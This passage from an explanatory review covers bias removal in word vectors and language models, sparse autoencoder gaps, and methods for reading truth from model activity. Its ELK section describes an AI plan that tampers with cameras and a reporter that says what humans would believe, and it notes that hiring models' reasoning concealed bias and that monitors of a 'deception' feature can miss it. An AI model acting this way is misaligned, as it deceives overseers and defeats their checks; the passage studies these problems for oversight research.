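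Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this pattern in real vectors. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition, and used a clustering program without gender labels to split them into two groups. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. They tested the corrected Google News vectors and a version of GloVe that other researchers had trained to concentrate gender in a single number, which users could delete.

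| Vectors | Clusters match gender | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News, direction removed | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe, original | 100% | 98.65% |
| GloVe, gender concentrated in one number | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations, such as "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football", but had no reliable way to measure how many remained.

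Some of this clustering may reflect subject matter. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the most male ones "rookie" and "teammates", so a program could partly reproduce the division by separating sport from clothing and childcare, a distinction worth keeping. But a program that screens résumés using these vectors could still learn to favour words typical of men's résumés, even if none of those words is explicitly gendered. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more realistic danger than offensive analogies.

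### Erasing what a linear reader can use

Iterative nullspace projection removes multiple gender directions from word vectors. Researchers train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, remove the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier until linear classifiers can no longer predict gender. This can take dozens of rounds, and each one may also remove useful information.

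*LEACE* (2023) presents a one-step method called least-squares concept erasure. It relies on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because a linear classifier's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Its average output over all the women's vectors therefore equals its output for the women's average vector, and the same holds for men. If the two average vectors are identical, so are the average outputs. The usual measures of training error are convex, which means that replacing a group's outputs with their average never increases the group's average error. Giving everyone the same output therefore works at least as well as giving them different ones.

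Many changes would make the averages equal, and the method picks the one that moves the vectors least. Let μ be the overall average, δ the difference between the two groups' averages and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. For two groups, if Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

The fraction is a linear estimate of how far x lies towards one group, and the formula moves x back by that amount along the line between the averages. There is only one such line, so the method removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. The difference from repeated projection is clearest for part of speech, which has 18 values. Twenty rounds of projection removed 360 dimensions from the language model BERT and left some of the information, while least-squares erasure removed 17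 and left none that a linear classifier could use.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose that on some measure half the women score +1 and half −1, while all the men score 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier cannot use the score to tell women from men, but the squared score is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the data, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

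*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a simple weighted sum can still help rank people by gender even when its average is the same for women and men. For instance, if nine women in ten score +1, the tenth scores −9 and all the men score 0, both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen woman outranks a randomly chosen man 90% of the time.

*LEACE* tested its erasure method on short biographies, using BERT's vectors to predict each person's profession. After the erasure, a linear classifier could guess gender no better than chance. To measure bias, the paper took the gap between the shares of women and men in each profession whose profession was predicted correctly, and combined these gaps over all professions.

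| | Professions identified correctly | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Gender erased | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Gender erased, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier on the altered vectors restored most of the gap, even though the classifier was linear and gender was no longer linearly readable. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns averages over everyone, while the gap compares people within one profession. The average vectors for female and male surgeons can still differ if opposite differences in other professions cancel out that difference overall. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore contrasts the global condition with a stricter one that applies separately within each category of the task.

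*LEACE* also applied erasure to a whole network, in a procedure called concept scrubbing. It erases a concept at every layer in turn, so that later layers cannot rebuild it from what earlier ones left. The paper tested this with parts of speech, not gender. Scrubbing this information raised the prediction error of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 language model, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions made no difference. The model evidently depended on linearly readable information about grammar, although its layers are nonlinear.

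### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Modern chatbots receive extra training to avoid prejudiced answers, and they do well when researchers ask about prejudice directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. Some questions didn't include enough information to answer, and a prejudiced model might respond by blaming one group. On 98% of these questions, GPT-4 correctly said there wasn't enough information.

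They then adapted the Implicit Association Test for models whose vectors are not public. The prompt gives the model two words, such as "girl" and "boy", and a mixed list of school subjects, and asks it to write one of the two after each subject. If N counts the subjects of each kind that the model assigns to each word, then

bias = N(girl, arts) / N(girl, all) + N(boy, science) / N(boy, all) − 1.

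A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, and a balanced one scores 0. In one answer, GPT-4 gave "girl" five arts subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts subjects. That answer scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

One study used 33,600 prompts to test eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. It found significant bias for 19 of the stereotypes. Race produced the largest effects, followed by gender, and larger models tended to be more biased.

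To see whether the associations affect decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 invent profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with the statement that women are bad at managing people. When GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decision task closely mirrored the association test, which may have strengthened the link between them. Bias was weaker when the model judged one person at a time. It said yes 91% of the time when asked if female students should study science, and 100% of the time when asked if they should study the humanities.

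The association test forces the model to choose when there is no right answer. A model that recognizes the stereotype and assumes it is supposed to give it would get the same score as one that discriminates. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its own associations when asked "Could you be wrong?" But when Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own answers, it mostly failed to notice the bias. They recommend the test as a first warning. They do not think a model should necessarily score zero, since a model with no knowledge of stereotypes could not detect them.

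Other researchers have found the pattern in newer models. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports little explicit but marked implicit stereotyping in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (November 2026) applied a word association test to Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch shared by speakers of several ethnic backgrounds. Every model tested associated Straattaal words with the names of people from migrant families, and Standard Dutch with other names. The effect was strongest in larger and newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, and minimal in Qwen3-30B. This confirms that newer models form such associations, but for ethnicity rather than gender. The association may also be partly accurate, if people from migrant families do use Straattaal more.

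### Hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested how language models screen job applicants, a task far removed from word association. The researchers took real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

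With simple prompts, the instructions kept the difference in interview rates between groups below two percentage points for all four open-weight models whose results the researchers plotted. The researchers then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the difference for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed racial differences of 6 to 9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed the differences, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

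Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The effects of gender were similar to those of race but generally smaller. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the bias was about as large when they deleted that language.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. The researchers examined the 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent group changed the decision, and found no mention of race or gender in the model's reasoning.

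To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal activity. They ran each model on a separate set of artificial decision problems and calculated its average activity for each group. The difference between the averages, rescaled to allow for how much each unit normally varies, gave a direction u for gender and another for race. They set the target b halfway between the two groups' positions along that direction. For each direction, they then changed every activity vector v to

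v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

at every word and in every layer. If the average activity for men lay at 5 along the gender direction and the average for women at 1, every applicant would now lie at 3. Bolukbasi's method would have put them all at 0, where the activity might never normally be. In early trials, setting the directions to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the researchers removed the names and suggested race through membership of a college's alumni network, even though they had calculated the directions from explicit information. The main drawback was some loss of general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, a standard exam.

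| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This result is better than those of the early corrections to word vectors, but the test was also easier. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether a new classifier could recover gender from the altered vectors, while Karvonen and Marks tested only whether the model's decisions still depended on it. Karvonen and Marks do not claim to have removed every association, and a nonlinear classifier might still find gender in the edited activity. A sparse dictionary of the model's activity can instead be used to switch off individual gender concepts. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so an employer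 using a commercial model through its public interface cannot apply them. The prompts also usually lacked a job description, which a real screener would have.

The hiring bias ran opposite to the stereotypes that Bai and colleagues found. The question format may explain part of the difference, since the models in Bai and colleagues' study had to divide two roles between two people, while the hiring models judged one applicant at a time and were told not to discriminate. A model can therefore represent gender in much the same way in both tasks and still favour men in one and women in the other, so an employer can't predict the direction of a hiring bias from a word association test.

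## Learned concept dictionaries that leave gaps

Linear concept erasure and the edit that Karvonen and Marks made to hiring models both need labelled examples of the concept they remove. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list a model's concepts without anyone choosing them in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and people then name the entries. The names can be misleading. For example, an entry that seems to stand for "words starting with S" may fail to activate on the word "short", even though the language model can identify that word's first letter.

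### Rewriting activity as dictionary entries

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more features than it has units. Each feature has its own direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many units, and only a few features are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the model's activity, x, into a list of activations, z, with one number for each dictionary entry. Most of these numbers are zero and none is negative. Its decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its activation and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. In the standard version, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimizes the average of

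‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the entries' activations, weighted by λ. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also fixes the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the largest activations.

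Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries each for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. That is 32 entries for each number in the layer's activity. Between 80 and 320 entries were active at a time, depending on the version of the dictionary. People or another language model name an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

### Why an entry falls silent

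*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls the gaps feature absorption and traces them to the sparsity penalty. Absorption arises when one concept, the child, occurs only together with a more general one, the parent. Let p and c be perpendicular directions of length 1, with p for the parent "starts with S" and c for the child, the word "short". The model's activity is p + c for "short" and p for other words starting with S. A dictionary can represent "short" in two ways.

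| Entries active on "short" | Activations | Total | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One along p and one along c | 1 and 1 | 2 | p + c |
| One along p + c | √2 | about 1.41 | p + c |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a penalty about 29% lower. In the second, the "starts with S" entry must be inactive on "short", because otherwise the reconstruction would include p twice. The encoder can do this by measuring activity along p − c, which gives p · (p − c) = 1 for other S words and (p + c) · (p − c) = 0 for "short".

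Training can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the child's entry takes over a share δ of the parent's direction, so that it points along c + δp, while the parent's activation on "short" falls to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, entries can have any length, so the total activation is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If every entry has length 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2. In both cases, every step towards full absorption reduces the penalty without adding error.

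The researchers also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's entry stopped activating when the child was present. Even when the child occurred alone 5% of the time, the parent's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present. Autoencoders that keep only the largest activations have the same fault, because absorption leaves room for another entry among those kept.

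### Words that the letter entries skip

To test this in real models, Chanin and colleagues used spelling, where the right answers are known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained linear probes to read the first letter from the model's activity, then looked for the dictionary entry that best matched each probe.

In one dictionary of about 16,000 entries, the entry that best matched "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means that an entry responds to every word starting with S and to nothing else. It responded to most of these words but not to "short", which instead activated an entry for variants of "short". That entry's direction was only slightly aligned with the probe for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main entry's, but its activation was about five times as large. It therefore contributed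 about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main entry did on other S words.

Switching off the "short" entry made the model much less confident that the word starts with S. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the entry. The model therefore used the fact that "short" starts with S, and the gap was only in the dictionary.

The absorption rate is the share of words that the probe classifies correctly but for which a different entry is active in place of the letter's own entries. The measure counts a case only if the letter's own entries are completely inactive and one other entry clearly has the largest effect on the answer, so it probably underestimates the problem. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had published. It was more common in larger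 dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later measured a rate of 0.49 for a standard design with 65,536 entries, of which an average of 40 were active at a time, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

People usually name an entry by looking at texts where it is active, so they can easily miss gaps where it should have been active but wasn't. A spelling gap is harmless, but Chanin and colleagues warn that the same fault could matter in an entry meant to track bias or deception. Someone monitoring a "deception" entry might see no activity because a more specific entry had absorbed that kind of deception.

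### Splitting and hedging

Absorption is a form of feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace a general one. In a case of ordinary splitting, one dictionary had separate entries for words starting with "l" and "L". This does less harm than absorption because both entries are easy to recognize and together they cover the whole concept.

A smaller dictionary has fewer specific entries to absorb the general ones, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few entries mixes related features together. Suppose there is room for only one entry, the parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs, and parent and child occur together in 10%. An entry along the parent's direction p leaves an average squared error of 0.10. The best single direction is about 0.96p + 0.29c, where c is the child's direction. It reduces the error to 0.07 but represents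 neither concept cleanly.

This hedging comes from the reconstruction term, so lowering the sparsity penalty does not remove it. The researchers found it in dictionaries of every size from 128 to 65,536 entries, and it was worst in the smallest. Changing the dictionary's size therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian matryoshka dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 entries had to reconstruct the activity on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries, the main part of the training error is

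Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖².

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 entries and "short" comes later. If the general entry responds to "short", the smallest dictionary leaves out only c, for a squared error of 1. If it doesn't respond, both p and c are left out, and the squared error is 2. Reducing this error therefore favors a general entry that keeps responding to "short".

With an average of 40 active entries, the results were as follows.

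| | Standard dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Entries needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested version took about 50% longer to train. It also helped with a small model trained on children's stories. For that model, a standard dictionary of 300 entries had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a standard dictionary of 1,000 entries, the entry for female words did not cover "Lily", which had its own entry. A nested dictionary of 25,000 entries had both a general entry without gaps and a specific one for "Lily".

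The less visible drawback is hedging, which occurs because the inner dictionaries are small. Chanin and colleagues reduced it by giving each inner dictionary's error about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one's. This kept absorption low and improved several other scores, but it eliminated neither absorption nor hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful entries will appear when training is repeated.

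Other remedies change the training in different ways. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption in two small language models after masking broke up patterns of words that occur together. *C²R* (2026) presents a penalty calculated over whole batches of examples. With this penalty, the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no worse than common letters such as C and S, although a batch-wide penalty might be expected to work less well for rare concepts.

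### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues used a dictionary to correct a classifier whose error could not be detected from its training data. They trained the classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the intended feature, profession, and the spurious one, gender, always occurred together, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun.

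Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each dictionary entry affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep those with a large effect. Here there were 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each entry and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies.
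3. Set the irrelevant entries to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data, with those entries still switched off.

They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse, so 50% is ideal.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
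|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 entries | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had corrected it without any biographies of female professors or male nurses. The missing information came from people, who knew that gender should not determine the answer. Their judgement was also reliable, since choosing the 55 entries using gender labels gave the same overall accuracy and a lower worst-group score, 62.9%.

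The dictionary was important because the model's single units were too hard to interpret. Even when the researchers used balanced data to choose 55 units to switch off, accuracy reached only 75.5%. But a method that compared each biography with a set of named concepts, without a dictionary, reached 83.3%, so the dictionary was not responsible for the whole improvement.

Gender was also an easy case, because people readily recognize words such as "she" and know they are irrelevant to a profession. Absorption could make the method less reliable. In the dictionary for children's stories, removing the general entry for female words would leave the gender information that the "Lily" entry had absorbed. Someone could easily keep the "Lily" entry, thinking it stood only for a name.

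### Tests on practical tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on dictionary entries with simpler ones trained directly on the language model's activity. They used 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing whether a headline came from a front page. The dictionary classifiers did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. They had no overall advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, and often did worse under distribution shift.

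One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best entry had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all. The entry had learned something closer to an English expression than to the concept its name suggested. The researchers also had a language model rank entries by relevance and discarded the less relevant ones, much as in SHIFT. For the "living room" task, this raised the AUC on French texts by only 0.024, since the main problem was that even the relevant entry did not carry over to French.

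The dictionaries did reveal a spurious feature in a dataset of human and AI-written text. An entry that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. However, the researchers also made this discovery by running an ordinary classifier on a large collection of text and looking at what activated it most.

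Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that dictionaries also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Partly for this reason, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

These results are compatible with SHIFT because the tasks are different. A probe has an advantage when the labels identify what to look for. In the biographies, the labels could not distinguish profession from gender, so a probe trained on them would have had the same fault as the original classifier. The negative results make dictionaries less attractive as detectors, but people may still be able to use dictionaries to find unwanted features that the labels do not reveal. SHIFT is encouraging evidence that they can, though it comes from only one pair of professions and one very small model.

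More basically, the entries may not correspond to the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. These three recovered mainly the most common features, which is consistent with how variance-based methods tend to capture strong signals. The fourth design recovered 43%.

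The researchers also trained dictionaries on real language models while keeping some parts of each dictionary at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones on how easily their entries could be described (0.87 compared with 0.90), classification from a few entries (0.69 compared with 0.72), and targeted changes to a model's answers (0.73 compared with 0.72). The remaining parts could still learn, so this does not show that trained entries are meaningless, but good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right concepts.

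Even a benchmark based on SHIFT can be misleading. The benchmark measures how well removing dictionary entries corrects a deliberately biased classifier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that the score sometimes fell as a dictionary trained and, with some settings, was higher for artificial dictionaries that matched the true features less well. Nested dictionaries had scored much better than other designs on this benchmark, but their lower absorption rates are stronger evidence of an improvement. Chanin did not, however, test the reliability of the absorption measure.

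## The search for a truth signal inside language models

Marks and colleagues could correct their biography classifier because people knew that it should not use gender to predict someone's profession. People don't know the right answer to some other questions, such as whether a very long computer program contains a hidden fault. If an AI model has worked out the answer, people could in principle read it from the model's internal activity. They would have to find the model's learned category for true statements, but the methods for finding it often pick out a different category.

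### Knowledge that people cannot check

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Latent knowledge is information a model uses in its predictions but does not necessarily report. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The system's predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the cameras will show, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with a camera, could also produce a good video. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the swap or the tampering somewhere, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

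They could add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions about simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Occurs in training |
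|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | No | Yes | No |

This is complete confounding again, as with the coin and the end of the level. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training even favours the human simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

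Translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's may be complicated. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes this translation as the core difficulty.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to avoid human answers altogether. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

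Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻), run a language model on both versions and record its activity. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to turn the activity into a probability, p, that the statement is true. For each question, the training error, or loss, is

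L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. For the question about cats, four possible probes would score as follows.

| p(cats are mammals) | p(cats are not mammals) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
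| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so the first probe assigns a probability of 85% to cats being mammals. The last probe is wrong but has zero loss, and a probe that got every question wrong in this way would also have zero loss. The method can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy with each group labelled as true and reported the higher figure.

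The researchers tested six models on ten datasets, leaving one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the data. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when they asked the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

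### Why any yes-or-no feature fits

The argument for CCS was that few features of a statement besides its truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h(q) be such a feature, equal to 1 or 0 for each question q, and take the probe

p(x⁺) = h(q), p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

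The first term of the loss is then

[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0.

The second is the square of the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q). One of these is always 0, so this term is 0 too. The loss is a sum of squares and can't be lower than zero, which makes the probe optimal. Its answer to each question is

½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q),

so it reports the feature h and nothing else.

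For example, h could be whether the question contains a digit. The table gives p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) for a probe that tracks truth and for one that tracks digits.

| Question | Truth probe | Digit probe |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both have zero loss on every question. With ten questions there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and all of them have the same loss, much as Watanabe's count is the same for every pair of birds. A second theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, covers probes that are less than certain. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

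The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe can't compute every feature from a model's activity, and training might still tend to find the truth first. That depends on inductive bias, which the researchers tested by experiment.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and two simpler methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, using questions about whether film reviews were positive or negative. The simpler methods were principal component analysis, applied to the difference between the two versions of each question, and a clustering program. With ordinary prompts, all three methods identified the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment, the same as guessing. The simpler methods now mostly separated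 "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, some of them perfectly, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

The model's activity must have combined the added word with the answer "positive" or "negative". A probe that detected only "Banana" would have failed, because the word appears in both versions of a question and the probe would give both the same probability. This meaningless combination produced a stronger signal than the sentiment did.

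Real datasets don't contain random words like these, so another experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from her on each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training to follow instructions, was more resistant, but it showed much the same pattern when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, rather than tracking Alice's beliefs.

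In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as someone who disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while doing well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic.

Small changes to a natural prompt also affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally. These instructions should have made no difference if the methods were detecting what the model takes to be true.

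CCS and principal component analysis also agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, although only CCS uses the logic of negation. This suggests both mostly find the strongest signal, for the reasons given in the discussion of small networks. Adding more rules of logic might exclude "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude Alice. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, and it would be useful for a model trained on the internet to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

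### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, adds a different requirement. The correct labels should follow a single concept, so a model that has seen most of them should be able to predict the rest. If D is a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, its score is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D),

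where P is the probability that the language model gives to the label, I(D) counts the contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose the model has to label these four claims true or false:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test.

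Logical consistency requires only that claims 1 and 2 get different labels, and that claims 3 and 4 do too. "False, true, false, true" and "true, false, false, true" both meet this requirement, and a perfectly confident CCS probe would have zero loss with either. ICM scores the first higher, because a model given an example that labels honesty as harmless will predict the same label for correct code.

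Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

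| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The existing labels for the first two tasks were the benchmarks' correct answers. For the third, they were the judgements of single human annotators, and ICM did better than those judgements.

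ICM also did well at telling which of two blog posts a man had written, a task that people find hard. Human annotators were right 60% of the time and ICM almost 80%, about the same as training on the true labels. In a larger trial, the researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and trained a version of the Claude 4 Sonnet assistant on those labels. On average, its scores from an automatic scorer matched those of an assistant trained on Anthropic's usual human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

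Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM could not solve. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one that mentioned the sun always counted as better. They asked the model which poem was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The researchers call such a concept "not salient" to the model, meaning that the model doesn't readily apply it to the task.

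The sun example is artificial, and a user could fix it by mentioning the sun in the prompt. It would be more troubling if the prompt named the right concept but another concept were more salient.

### Stress tests with stronger distractions

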